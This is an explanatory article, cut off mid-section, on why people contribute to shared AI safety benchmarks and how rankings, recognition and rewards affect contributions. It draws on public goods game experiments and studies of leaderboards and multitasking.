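# Incentives for Contributors to Shared Public AI Safety Benchmarks

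## What is a shared AI safety benchmark, and why might too few people work on it?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A safety benchmark tests for harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to build a weapon or giving dangerous advice to someone in distress. Many safety benchmarks are shared. People from different organisations write the tasks, build the software, check each other's work and fix what breaks, often without pay, and developers, regulators and the public all use the results. Why these people contribute, and whether rankings, recognition or money would lead more of them to do so, are questions for economics and psychology as much as for computer science. Most of the good evidence comes from outside AI, from laboratory games, Wikipedia, open-source software and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer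 site for programmers.

### How a safety benchmark differs from other benchmarks

A safety benchmark measures an AI system's potential to cause harm, whereas most benchmarks measure how well a system does something. A system can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI language models. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, but it may be less safe because it knows enough to help with weapon design and GPT-2 does not. What counts as harm also depends on who is asking, since the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

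AILuminate is a fairly simple example. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a community for measuring the speed of machine learning systems, runs it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. The tester sends a chatbot thousands of single prompts like "How do I make a bomb?" in 12 hazard categories, which range from violent crime to specialised advice on money or health. Several language models trained for the job judge whether each reply violates a written standard, and human raters check a small share of those judgements. The chatbot's results determine its grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts hidden and has published only a tenth of a separate set of 12,000 practice prompts.

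### What people contribute, and who they are

A contributor is anyone who adds something to a shared benchmark. The work comes in six kinds.

| Contribution | What the contributor does |
|---|---|
| Items | Writes prompts or tasks, with a correct answer or a standard for judging replies |
| Code | Builds the software that runs the items on a system and scores the output |
| Review | Checks other people's items, labels or code before they go in |
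| Error reports | Points out faulty items, wrong labels or broken scoring |
| Results | Runs the benchmark on a system and publishes the score |
| Upkeep | Repairs faults, replaces stale items, decides when to retire the benchmark |

Maintainers keep a benchmark running after its launch and do much of the review. In a shared code repository such as Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI evaluations, they also have to look at every pull request (a proposed change to the code).

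Few people have all the skills needed to build a benchmark. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, give the example of testing whether a system can pick out medical terms in Mexican health records. This takes a practising clinician to settle the right answers, a machine learning engineer to turn them into a scoring function, a statistician to make the sample representative, and a developer to package the test so that it runs. Review can also take more work than it seems. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, including one who had built a benchmark on mental health. He had to hold repeated group discussions and several rounds of labelling with his expert annotators because clinicians disagreed about what was harmful.

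The AILuminate paper gives a good idea of who contributes. Its roughly one hundred authors come from chip makers, Google, Meta, many universities, American national laboratories, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office, and a handful list themselves as independent. The working group was open to all. Volunteers led its eight workstreams, contractors handled most business and infrastructure decisions, and paid suppliers wrote prompts. "Volunteer" can mean different things here. Many of these people presumably took part with their employer's approval and on its salary, while a graduate student might fix a scoring bug at night in their own time. The same reward may mean very different things to the two of them.

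Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about how independent the field is.

Experts who volunteer their judgement also give up what they could be paid for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses pay records from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more. The records are not specific to safety items, but a doctor who writes test items for free is probably giving up more than a doctor's ordinary wage.

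### Where the shortage lies

Yu and colleagues found 210 safety benchmarks to review, so there is no shortage in number. The gaps are in what the benchmarks cover and in what happens after publication.

Of those 210, 170 test for known risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new variants of a known type of failure, and only two look for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Just one of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, which they blamed on cost and weak incentives. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost his motivation because he never learned whether anyone was using it. The interviews show how benchmarks come to be neglected but not how common this is, because they covered only five people, recruited through professional networks and social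 media.

Published results are also scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks, a wider group that includes safety, "remains sparse". AI News noted that most cells in the report's table of responsible AI results are empty, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scores on more than two of the benchmarks. The table covers models from around the end of 2025.

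People start many safety benchmarks, but they are much less likely to maintain them, extend them to unfamiliar risks or report scores on them. One plausible reason is that creating a benchmark leads to a publication, while repairing one seldom does.

### The public goods argument

Economists usually explain shortages of this kind by free riding, which means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. A public good is something that people can use without paying and without using it up. A shared benchmark fits this definition because one laboratory's use does not stop another laboratory from using it, and a regulator can read the scores without having paid for any test items. Everyone therefore has some reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

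Esposito and Zhang formalize the argument by supposing that a benchmark's validity is worth V to society, but that the private producer who pays for it captures only a fraction α of that value. Society does best by investing until one more unit of effort adds as much to V as it costs. The producer stops earlier, when α times the added value equals the cost. In a made-up example where an investment of I units is worth 20√I and each unit costs 1, the best level for society is 100 units, but a producer who captures 30 percent of the value stops at 9.

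The size of the real gap is unknown because nobody has measured α for any benchmark, and Esposito and Zhang list it among their open questions. The argument establishes only that people will do too little of the work if they capture just part of its value.

Researchers study the same problem in the laboratory with the public goods game. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot, which then pays everyone equally, whether they gave or not. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual payoff rule. In plain symbols:

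payoff = e − c + p × (sum of all contributions)

Here e is the endowment, c is the player's own contribution, and p is the marginal return, the amount each player gets back from each unit in the pot. The game poses a dilemma when p is below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players, because a player who contributes a unit then gets back less than a unit, while the group as a whole gets back more.

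Take three players with an endowment of 10 each and p = 0.6.

| Contributions | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 18, 18, 18 |
| 0, 10, 10 | 22, 12, 12 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 16, 16, 6 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |

If all three players give everything, the pot holds 30 and each player receives 18. If nobody gives, each keeps 10. If two give everything and the third free rides, the free rider keeps 10 and receives 12 from the pot, for a total of 22. Whatever the other two do, a player who holds back 10 units keeps all 10 and receives only 6 less from the pot. A purely selfish player therefore gives nothing, and three purely selfish players end up with 10 each instead of 18.

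### What people do in the game

Real players are more generous than that, at least at first. *Nudge for (the Public) Good* reports that contributions usually start at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment and then fall quickly as the game repeats. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* re-examines a 27-period experiment in which average giving dropped from 6.53 tokens in the first period to 1.64 by the ninth and 1.07 by the last. The median player was giving nothing by period 3, but 21 percent of players still contributed at the end.

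The most popular explanation is conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. To detect it, experimenters ask each player in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such studies in which 61.3 percent of players were conditional cooperators and 19.2 percent were free riders. When a group contains both types, the decline follows almost automatically. The conditional cooperators start out hopeful, see that the average is lower than what they gave, and cut back, which lowers the average again.

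Another possible explanation for the decline in giving is that players are mostly selfish but confused at first, and give less as they work out the rules. *The stability of conditional cooperation* sets out both hypotheses, and Hausladen and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved, though a widely held view is that both play a part. The difference matters to anyone running a benchmark, because showing people that others are contributing their share should help if the decline comes from discouragement, but not if early giving was only a mistake.

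Contributions do not always decline. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds of the game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, and rarely converged afterward. Groups in which about 60 percent of members gave more than the norm in the opening rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. The researchers estimate that when the others changed how much they gave in one round, a player's own giving changed almost one for one in the next. People with more friends in the village were more likely to reach the high path and stay on it.

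Individuals can be erratic too. In a pooled set of 2,938 players, Hausladen and colleagues classed 21.4 percent as "Switchers", who go back and forth between giving and holding back. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, so someone who stops giving early on has not necessarily quit for good.

Lining up a core of visible contributors before launch may help a benchmark, but this is only a reasonable guess from these games. The players divided money that the experimenters had given them, over a few dozen rounds at most, while benchmark contributors may have to spend weekends on someone else's scoring code.

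### Where the game fits badly

Players in the laboratory know exactly what p is, and they usually see what the others gave. Benchmark developers often know neither. The developer who gave up on maintaining his benchmark had put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and presented it at a conference, but he still could not tell whether anyone had adopted it. His problem looks more like a lack of feedback than free riding, and the remedy may be as simple as telling people that their work is in use.

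A more awkward difference is that using a test item can ruin it. Once a prompt is public, developers may train their systems on it, either deliberately or by scraping the web, and a good score may then reflect memorization rather than safety. One person interviewed by Li and colleagues said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item's usefulness depends on how close its difficulty is to the limit of what the best systems can do, multiplied by one minus its exposure, so a fully exposed item is worth nothing. They still classify benchmarks as goods that use does not deplete, which is true of scores but doubtful for published prompts.

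This is why AILuminate has hidden prompts. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live items secret for benchmarks in general and making the procedures public, including who governs the benchmark, how experts are selected and when old items are retired. But contributors who write hidden items cannot point to them in public, and outsiders cannot find errors in items they never see.

Some contributors also gain something for themselves. Let b be the private benefit, in money, reputation or enjoyment, that a player gets from each unit of his or her own contribution. With b added to the payoff rule, a player gains by contributing whenever p + b is greater than 1. If p = 0.6, any b above 0.4 is enough to remove the dilemma for that player. In a benchmark with thousands of users, one volunteer's p is probably close to zero, so b has to be close to 1 or higher. A company that relies on the benchmark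 every week has a higher p, so a smaller b is enough.

Private benefit can also encourage the wrong kind of contribution. Esposito and Zhang point out that when scores affect sales or regulation, firms gain by steering a benchmark towards tests on which they already do well. They can do this by influencing which items are included, without changing the scoring.

Daniel and colleagues are hopeful that organisations would contribute to shared benchmarks. They propose LatamBoard, an open hub for Latin American benchmarks, where companies and universities that release their internal tests would get named credit and brand visibility. Contributors would also benefit from the tests that others release in turn, a form of conditional cooperation among institutions. The idea is sensible but has no results yet, and Li and colleagues note that companies rarely release their internal evaluations. The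 proposal also leaves open who would maintain the benchmarks and who would pay for the computing. Its claim that a benchmark is "built once, and measured forever" is hard to reconcile with prompts that expire, a problem Daniel and colleagues acknowledge but do not solve.

Their other argument, which counts against the whole public goods explanation, is that doctors, lawyers and agronomists may stay away from benchmarks because they cannot write a scoring function, even if they are willing to help. If so, prizes and rankings will not bring them in, but better authoring tools might.

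### Two kinds of leaderboard and three kinds of motive

Benchmarks already attract plenty of competition, mostly among AI systems. A model leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by benchmark score, and the credit goes to whoever built the top system. A contributor leaderboard ranks the people or teams who contribute to the benchmark itself. A popular model leaderboard may draw attention to a benchmark without benefiting the people who wrote its items or fixed its labels. Yu and colleagues come closer to rewarding contributors, calling for portals where outsiders could submit newly discovered failures, have them checked, and receive credit when the failures are added to a new version, though such credit need not involve a ranking. In laboratory experiments, researchers have gone further and tied players' payoffs to their rank as givers, which changes how much they gain by giving.

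Whether any of this works depends on why people contribute. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because the activity itself is satisfying, as when a programmer enjoys hunting down a bug. Extrinsic motivation is the wish to do it for a separate result, such as money, status or a job. Image motivation is the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as generous or able. One person can have all three at once, but they do not simply add up, because an outside reward or a contest may reduce an existing wish to help. This effect is known as crowding out.

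## Does ranking contributors make them give more?

An organiser can tie rewards to rank, publish a ranking without rewards, or compare groups of contributors instead of individuals. The laboratory evidence is strongest for tying rewards to rank, which can get almost everyone in a group to give everything they have. Rankings without rewards have had mixed results. Comparisons between groups usually increase contributions, although the effect was small in the test that most resembles online volunteering.

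### When rank decides the payoff

In the basic public goods game, each unit in the shared pot pays every player the same marginal return, p. Ono, Ohtake and Hanaki (2026), in *Rank-Based Incentives in Team Production*, made the return depend on rank instead. The player who gives most gets p + a from each unit in the pot, the player who gives least gets p − a, and the returns for the ranks in between fall in even steps. In a group of n players, the one with rank r gets:

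return = p + a − 2a(r − 1) / (n − 1)

Players who tie get the average of the returns for the ranks they share. If everyone gives the same amount, everyone gets p, as in the basic game. The returns always average p, so ranking moves money from low givers to high givers without adding any. The parameter a determines how much rank matters.

To work out what selfish players would do, Ono and colleagues look for equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose first that everyone gives the full endowment e. The pot holds n × e, and each player receives p × n × e. A player who drops to zero keeps e but falls to last place, and so gets only p − a from each of the (n − 1) × e units that the others gave. Dropping to zero is a bad deal if

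p × n × e > e + (p − a) × (n − 1) × e

which simplifies to

a > (1 − p) / (n − 1)

A smaller cut in contribution is no better for the player. Anyone who has already fallen to last place does best to keep everything, because each unit they contribute returns less to them than the 1 it is worth if kept.

If nobody gives, each player ends up with e. A player who instead gives some amount c moves into first place and gets back (p + a) × c, which is less than c when p + a is below 1. In that case, giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

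With three players and p = 0.6, the two thresholds are a = 0.2 and a = 0.4. As a hand check, the table gives one player's payoff in each situation for an endowment of 10.

| a | Returns for first, second and third | All give 10 | Player drops to 0 while the others give 10 | Nobody gives | Player gives 10 while the others give 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
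| 0.15 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 1.05, 0.60, 0.15 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 10.5 |

At a = 0.15, a player gains 1 by dropping out when the others give everything, so full giving is unstable. At a = 0.30, dropping out loses that player 2, but giving when no one else does loses a player 1, so a group could settle at either full giving or no giving. At a = 0.45, a player gains by giving even when no one else does, so universal free riding is no longer an equilibrium.

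Ranking can still raise contributions when a = 0.15. If two players give 5 each, the third earns 14.5 by giving nothing, 14 by matching them and 16 by giving 6, because the extra unit puts that player alone in first place. Players therefore have a reason to keep outbidding each other until they reach the maximum. Nobody can go higher then, so a player again earns more by giving nothing than by matching the others.

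### What the players did

Ono and colleagues tested this at the University of Osaka in late 2025 with 192 students, 48 for each of the four values of a. The students played ten rounds in groups of three, with 10 points each per round. The software randomly regrouped them each round, so nobody could build a reputation or reciprocate. After each round, players learned their own contribution, return and payoff, and the group's total.

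Compared with the game without ranking, average contributions were 1.6 points higher at a = 0.15, 7.0 points higher at a = 0.30 and 7.2 points higher at a = 0.45. The share of players who gave all 10 points rose by about 20, 82 and 86 percentage points respectively. Contributions declined over the ten rounds at a = 0 and a = 0.15, as they usually do in public goods games, but stayed close to the maximum at a = 0.30 and a = 0.45.

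The big jump comes between 0.15 and 0.30, on either side of the 0.2 threshold the theory predicts. But Ono and colleagues tested no values in between, so the jump could lie anywhere in that range. The small effect at 0.15 is less certain than the large ones because they ran only two sessions for each value of a, and players mixed within each session.

Contributions levelled off above a = 0.30, but players at 0.30 were already giving nearly everything, so a stronger incentive had almost no room to raise contributions further. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that strong incentives add little where effort has no upper limit. Players at a = 0.30 settled on full giving even though universal free riding was also an equilibrium, so an organiser may not need to make first place valuable enough to make up for all the effort of the work.

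### Why fixed groups gave more

*Rank-Order Competition in the Voluntary Provision of Impure Public Goods*, by Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka, found high contributions under a weaker incentive. In the experiment, 64 students in New Zealand played in groups of four for 30 rounds. Each student received 50 cents per round, and the returns were 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 by rank. In the notation above, p is 0.5 and a is 0.15. Because a is below the threshold for full giving, which is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167, universal free riding was the only equilibrium.

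The players still contributed 38.5 cents on average, and 62.5 percent of all contributions were the full 50 cents. In a comparison condition with the same spread of returns, the computer assigned ranks at random, so players could do nothing to improve their own returns. These players gave 16.4 cents on average, and their contributions fell steadily. The difference must therefore come from players' ability to compete for rank.

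In the Osaka experiment, a = 0.15 raised contributions only slightly and did not stop the decline. Ono and colleagues attribute the difference from the New Zealand result to how players were grouped. The New Zealand groups stayed together for the whole experiment, so a player who gave generously could hope the others would respond in later rounds, and a player who cut back risked setting off a decline. The Osaka players would probably never be grouped with the same two people again.

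The temptation to free ride was also smaller in New Zealand. If the other three players give everything, a free rider there earns 102.5 cents instead of 100, a gain of 2.5 percent. The corresponding gain in Osaka is from 18 points to 19, or almost 6 percent. The New Zealand players also saw a sorted list of everyone's contributions after each round, whereas the Osaka players saw only the total. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them how much each difference matters.

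Regular contributors to a benchmark project, who review each other's pull requests for months, are more like the New Zealand groups. A weak rank incentive will probably have little effect on people who submit a single fix and leave, since they are more like the Osaka players.

### When people only see the ranking

Money accounts for at least some of the effect in those experiments. Most contributor leaderboards offer only visibility, and their effect depends heavily on whom the organiser names.

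Samek and Sheremeta (2013), in *Recognizing Contributors*, tested this with 160 Purdue University students, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five with a marginal return of 0.4. After every round, all players saw their group's five contributions ranked from highest to lowest. The experimenters varied only whose first names and photographs appeared next to the amounts: nobody's, everyone's, the top two contributors' or the bottom two's.

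Players gave 29.3 percent of their endowment when the screen showed no names and 55.3 percent when it showed everyone's. Naming only the top two contributors did not raise giving by a statistically significant amount, while naming only the bottom two raised it about as much as naming everyone. Samek and Sheremeta conclude that people care more about avoiding shame than about winning prestige, much as people tend to dislike a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

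When the screen named only the top two contributors, players who had given more than the median cut their contribution in the next round by about 18 of their 80 tokens, while those below the median raised theirs by only about 5. When it named only the bottom two, players above the median cut theirs by about 10, and those below raised theirs by about 14. One possible reason is that the named top givers felt taken advantage of, because they could see exactly how little the others had given while the others remained anonymous.

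Each condition had only eight groups, so a modest benefit from naming top givers could have gone undetected. Players also had to beat three others to earn prestige, so a list of everyone who has contributed at least ten accepted items might work differently. Still, the result is a warning for benchmark organisers, because a list of top contributors is the most obvious kind of leaderboard.

Showing a good example can also help by changing what people believe about others. Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz (2018), in *Designing Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Games*, showed groups of four a single anonymous contribution from the previous round, which was either the highest, the lowest or one picked at random. When players did not know how it had been chosen, seeing the highest contribution raised giving and seeing the lowest reduced it. When they did know, it made no difference which one they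 saw. People seem to discount an example once they know it was picked for being the best.

In a second experiment, Irlenbusch and colleagues gave each group a leader who profited from the group's contributions and could choose the feedback. Of the 47 leaders, 35 chose to show the highest contribution. This time contributions were the same whether or not the leaders disclosed their choice, presumably because players who knew that leaders had a choice guessed what the leaders would pick. A "contributor of the month" feature on a benchmark's website has the same problem, since every reader knows how the organiser chose the person.

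The information a ranking displays also matters. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 studies of public goods games with 5,565 participants. After adjusting for group size and marginal return, contributions were about 6 percentage points higher in games that showed what each person gave, and about 12 points lower in games that showed what each person earned. A likely reason is that the top earner is usually a free rider, so people who see a list of earnings learn to free ride. These comparisons are across experiments that differ in other ways, and only about a tenth of the games showed individual earnings. But they suggest that a contributor leaderboard should list work done and leave out the rewards people got for it.

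Rankings can also motivate people on tasks that benefit nobody else. In *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees*, Cadsby, Song and colleagues had 220 students and 340 factory workers in China add up numbers in three-minute rounds. In some sessions, participants learned their rank after each of the middle four rounds. On average, ranked students improved more than unranked ones, but ranked workers did not. People who disliked risk responded less to ranking in both groups, perhaps because the effort is certain while the resulting rank depends partly on luck. When pay was fixed, reading the ranking aloud was no more effective than telling people their own rank privately.

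That result supports sending a private message such as "you are in the top fifth of reviewers this month", which would spare people public embarrassment. But the participants had nothing else to do during the session, and the experimenters provided the money either way. The result may not apply to a volunteer who learns that she ranks 340th, because she can stop contributing.

### When groups compare themselves with other groups

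Organisers can also compare teams, which puts less pressure on any one person. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, had 216 students in Germany play 20 rounds in fixed groups. Players saw their own group's average contribution, and in half of the conditions they also saw the average of one other group. Neither group's contributions affected the other's earnings. Contributions were about 40 percent higher when players saw the other group's average.

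The comparison raised contributions overall because players responded more strongly when their group was behind than when it was ahead. Players whose group was behind raised their next contribution by about 0.28 tokens for each token of difference, while those whose group was ahead cut theirs by only about 0.15. The comparison also weakened the effect of conditional cooperation, which usually leads generous players to cut back. Conditional cooperation still had the stronger effect, though, so a generous player surrounded by free riders cut back even when the group was losing.

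Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015), in *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, found a similar contrast when they gave players feedback on both individual and group relative performance. Low-ranking individuals reduced their contributions, while low-ranking groups increased theirs. Both reactions were larger when the group's rank affected earnings. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* also reports a large rise in cooperation within groups when competition between groups affected payoffs, even though the groups changed every round.

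All of these players had money to divide and nothing else to do. *Stimulating Contributions to Public Goods through Information Feedback*, by Janssen, Lee and Sundaram, reports an experiment that is much closer to volunteering online. Over five days, 900 students at Arizona State University could earn points for their group by logging in to a website at the right times and clicking on imaginary green activities, such as carpooling in the morning. The group's points determined how much each member was paid, up to $25. Only some groups saw a leaderboard comparing them with other groups.

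Groups of five with a leaderboard averaged 516 points per person, against 464 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In groups of 20, a leaderboard that compared four subgroups of five made no visible difference, with an average of 525 points against 532 without one. Janssen and colleagues found a significant benefit only when they pooled the conditions and adjusted for other factors. They put it at around 5 percent, although the coefficient in their regression looks closer to 8 percent. A group's being near the top or bottom of the leaderboard had no detectable effect.

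In every condition, with or without the leaderboard, about a tenth of the students did almost nothing and another tenth earned at least 1,000 of a possible 1,250 points. The students were also strangers to one another, which may have weakened the leaderboard's effect. A benchmark team whose members know each other might care more about its place. Even so, 5 percent is a better guess than 40 percent for the effect of a team leaderboard on contributions to a benchmark.

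### What a benchmark could attach to rank

Angelovski and colleagues designed their scheme for goods that an organiser can share out unequally, such as theatre seats or time slots at a swimming pool. Everyone already has full access to an open benchmark, so the top contributor cannot receive a larger share. The organiser has to tie rank to something else that can be withheld, and each option has a drawback.

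| Reward tied to rank | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Free computing time | Someone has to pay for it, and it is useless to contributors who don't run models |
| Early access to new items | Developers could train their systems on the items |
| Early access to results | Other users have to wait |
| A vote on what goes into the benchmark | Companies could steer it towards tests that their systems already pass |
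| A named place on a public list | Cheap and compatible with openness, but naming only top givers may do little |

The thresholds give a rough idea of how large such rewards would have to be. Suppose a benchmark has 101 users and each unit of work is worth 0.02 units to each of them, or about 2 units to the whole group. Full giving is stable if a is above 0.98 / 100, or 0.0098. A user who fell to last place would therefore have to lose about half of the benefit they get from the benchmark. This is not possible for an open benchmark, especially because many of those who benefit, such as regulators and the public, are unable to contribute.

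Getting started is even harder, because the first contributor gains only if a is above 0.98. The benchmark can't provide a return that large without charging the lowest-ranked users, so early contributors need a private benefit from elsewhere. This calculation assumes selfish users and evenly spaced ranks. Real people are more generous, but the calculation shows why results from groups of three or four don't easily carry over to larger groups.

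Angelovski and colleagues suggest a version for goods that nobody can be kept from using, in which the two lowest givers in a group of four pay a tax that funds bonuses for the two highest. A consortium of companies could do something similar by charging lower membership fees to the firms that contribute most. Unpaid volunteers would presumably leave rather than pay for having done too little. The alternative is a prize funded from outside or from the common pot. In comparable public goods experiments, the prizes were worth 25 to 33 percent of the players' combined endowments.

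Unequal resources are another problem. Everyone in these games starts with the same endowment, so anyone can reach first place. But a graduate student who works on a benchmark at weekends can't outrank a company with ten engineers on it, so a reward for first place gives the student no reason to do more. Angelovski and colleagues raise the related worry that people may resent a scheme in which the rich get better access. Rewarding many ranks, or ranking companies and individuals separately, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

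Naming the lowest contributors is effective in the laboratory because the players cannot leave. Samek and Sheremeta point out that volunteers can leave, so attracting and keeping them comes first. They contrast volunteers with university alumni, who can hardly leave the group. When fundraising campaigns at several American universities publicised which graduating students had not given, more than 99 percent took part, compared with about 50 percent under the usual approach. The organiser of an AI safety benchmark cannot name most non-contributors because they are people the organiser has never heard of.

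Companies that develop leading AI systems are an exception, since everyone knows who they are and they can't easily leave the field. A benchmark organiser could publish a table showing how many items, reviews and results each of them has contributed, including zeros. This resembles the condition in which Samek and Sheremeta named everyone, and it would leave the benchmark fully open. It is unknown whether companies would respond as students do, and some might add low-quality items just to fill their row.

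Comparing teams takes less effort and is less likely to drive individuals away. AILuminate, for example, already divides its work among eight workstreams, and its organisers could show each one how many error reports the others resolved that month. The comparison would have to allow for the amount and difficulty of each team's work. A team that writes items on financial advice may need a week to settle a dispute, while a software team may resolve an error report in an hour.

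## When does ranking make people less willing to help one another?

Ranking can make people do more of whatever it counts, but only some of the work on a benchmark is easy to count. An organiser can easily see how many items each contributor has written, but it is much harder to measure a careful review, a well-researched error report or an hour spent showing a newcomer how the scoring code works. A leaderboard based on item counts may therefore lead contributors to write more items and do less of this other work.

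Ranking may also turn colleagues into rivals. Experiments have produced different results on how much this reduces helping, probably because they differ in how much the winner gets, what the ranking displays and whether helping a rival can lower the helper's own rank.

### When the ranking counts only one task

Economists call the first of these a multitasking problem. Two tasks draw on the same limited effort, so a reward for one pulls effort away from the other. *Monetary and Social Incentives in MultiTasking* (Stefan, Huber and colleagues, 2020) models a person who puts effort a into a good cause and effort b into paid work that an employer may rank. The burden of this effort is (a + b)² / 2, so extra effort of either kind is harder the more the person has already worked.

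In a made-up example, an hour of item writing is always worth 8 to a contributor. An hour of reviewing is worth 12 at first, and its value falls by 1 with each hour she reviews. The burden of an extra hour, on the same scale, equals the number of hours she has already worked, so she stops after 8 hours. She spends 4 of them reviewing, because by then another hour of reviewing is also worth only 8. Now suppose a ranking changes what an hour of item writing is worth to her.

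| Value of an hour of item writing | Hours writing items | Hours reviewing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no ranking) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 (she wants a better rank) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 (the ranking puts her off) | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In the second row, the ranking increases her total work by one hour and her item writing by two, so she spends one hour less on reviewing. Stefan and colleagues give two reasons why a ranking might put someone off, as in the third row. A person who already ranks high may care less about climbing further, and a high rank in paid work may be slightly embarrassing if it suggests neglect of the good cause.

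They tested the model online with 286 finance professionals, who solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test in four rounds of two minutes. Before seeing each puzzle, participants chose whether a correct answer would earn money for themselves or €10 for measles vaccines through UNICEF. A correct answer for themselves earned €5, €10 or €15, depending on their group. In two of the rounds, they then learned privately how their number of correct answers for themselves compared with those of 12 other professionals. Rank did not affect pay.

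People in the lower half of the ranking solved more puzzles in the next round and did a larger share of them for themselves, while people in the upper half solved fewer and did a smaller share for themselves. The change in total output was about 41 percentage points higher for the lower half than for the upper half, and the change in the share they solved for themselves was about 32 points higher. These reactions offset each other, so on average the ranking changed neither the number of puzzles people solved nor how they divided them.

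Those figures probably overstate the effect. Someone who has an unlucky first round will tend to do better in the second even without seeing a rank. Stefan and colleagues found no such pattern in the same people's unranked rounds, but they had sorted people by their results in the ranked rounds. Bad luck in the ranked rounds would not carry over to the unranked ones, so this check can't rule out luck as an explanation.

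More worrying for benchmarks, the people who cared most about the vaccines tended to rank low, because the ranking counted only puzzles that people solved for themselves. A leaderboard of item writers would likewise place a benchmark's most dedicated reviewers near the bottom. If the reaction in the experiment is real, it would draw those reviewers away from reviewing.

Not everyone would respond to a ranking. Without one, about 40 percent of the professionals worked only for themselves and about 30 percent only for the vaccines, so many had firm preferences. Top item writers may also react differently from top earners in the experiment, because writing safety tests is a public service and they have little reason to be embarrassed about doing a lot of it.

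Stefan and colleagues compare their participants to academics, who have to choose between publishing and serving their students and colleagues. Many benchmark contributors are academics who already face that choice, and a leaderboard that ranks them by item count would push them further away from review and repair work.

### When helping a rival can cost a place

Rankings can also discourage help directly. Chambers and Baker (2020), in *Robust Systems of Cooperation in the Presence of Rankings*, studied 592 people in 74 groups over more than 11,000 rounds of decisions. According to Todesco's *How Rankings Disrupt Cooperation and How Managers Can Restore It*, students, lecturers and staff at an American university repeatedly decided whether to give points to other members of their group, which counted as helping. Once each group had settled into a routine, the experimenters began showing some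 participants their performance rank, presumably based on how many points they held.

The odds that a participant would give were 0.36 times the odds in groups that received no such information. Todesco mentions fear of losing one's place and a feeling that the results were unfair as likely reasons. In the Center for Positive Organizations' *Job performance rankings don't have to kill cooperation* (2019), Baker described the dilemma that if he helps a colleague, the colleague may move ahead of him and get all the benefit.

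Other participants saw their rank together with a record of how much people had given. Their odds of giving were 1.87 times those of participants who saw only ranks. If people gave 70 percent of the time without any ranking, the two ratios would imply about 46 percent with ranks alone and 61 percent with ranks and giving records. Todesco reports that groups shown both returned almost to their earlier level after a brief dip, and the dip may be why the average recovery looks smaller.

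According to Chambers and Baker, the second display worked because people used the giving records to reduce what they saw as unfairness. A rank alone doesn't show whether the person at the top worked well with others or kept everything. With the records, participants could give points to people who had been generous and withhold them from people who hadn't, so generosity had a chance of being repaid. This fits Fiala and Suetens's finding that showing what people gave helps, but showing what they earned doesn't.

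The drop was largest in the groups that had been most generous before the ranking. This may be partly because a group that gives little cannot cut its giving by much. Even so, a badly chosen leaderboard could do the most damage to a benchmark whose contributors already help each other freely.

### Rivalry without less helping

People can feel competitive and still help one another. In *Does Relative Performance Information Lower Group Morale?* (2019), Heursen put 282 participants at the University of Zurich into groups of three for a timed general knowledge quiz. One set of participants learned only their own score, and a second also learned their rank in private. A third saw everyone's rank beside their photograph, and a fourth learned their rank in private and competed for a bonus of 5 Swiss francs.

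Each participant then answered ten new questions and could share any answer with the other two group members. If a shared answer was correct, the computer substituted it for their wrong answers to that question. Sharing cost the helper about 0.06 francs, and each corrected answer earned the recipient 1.5 francs.

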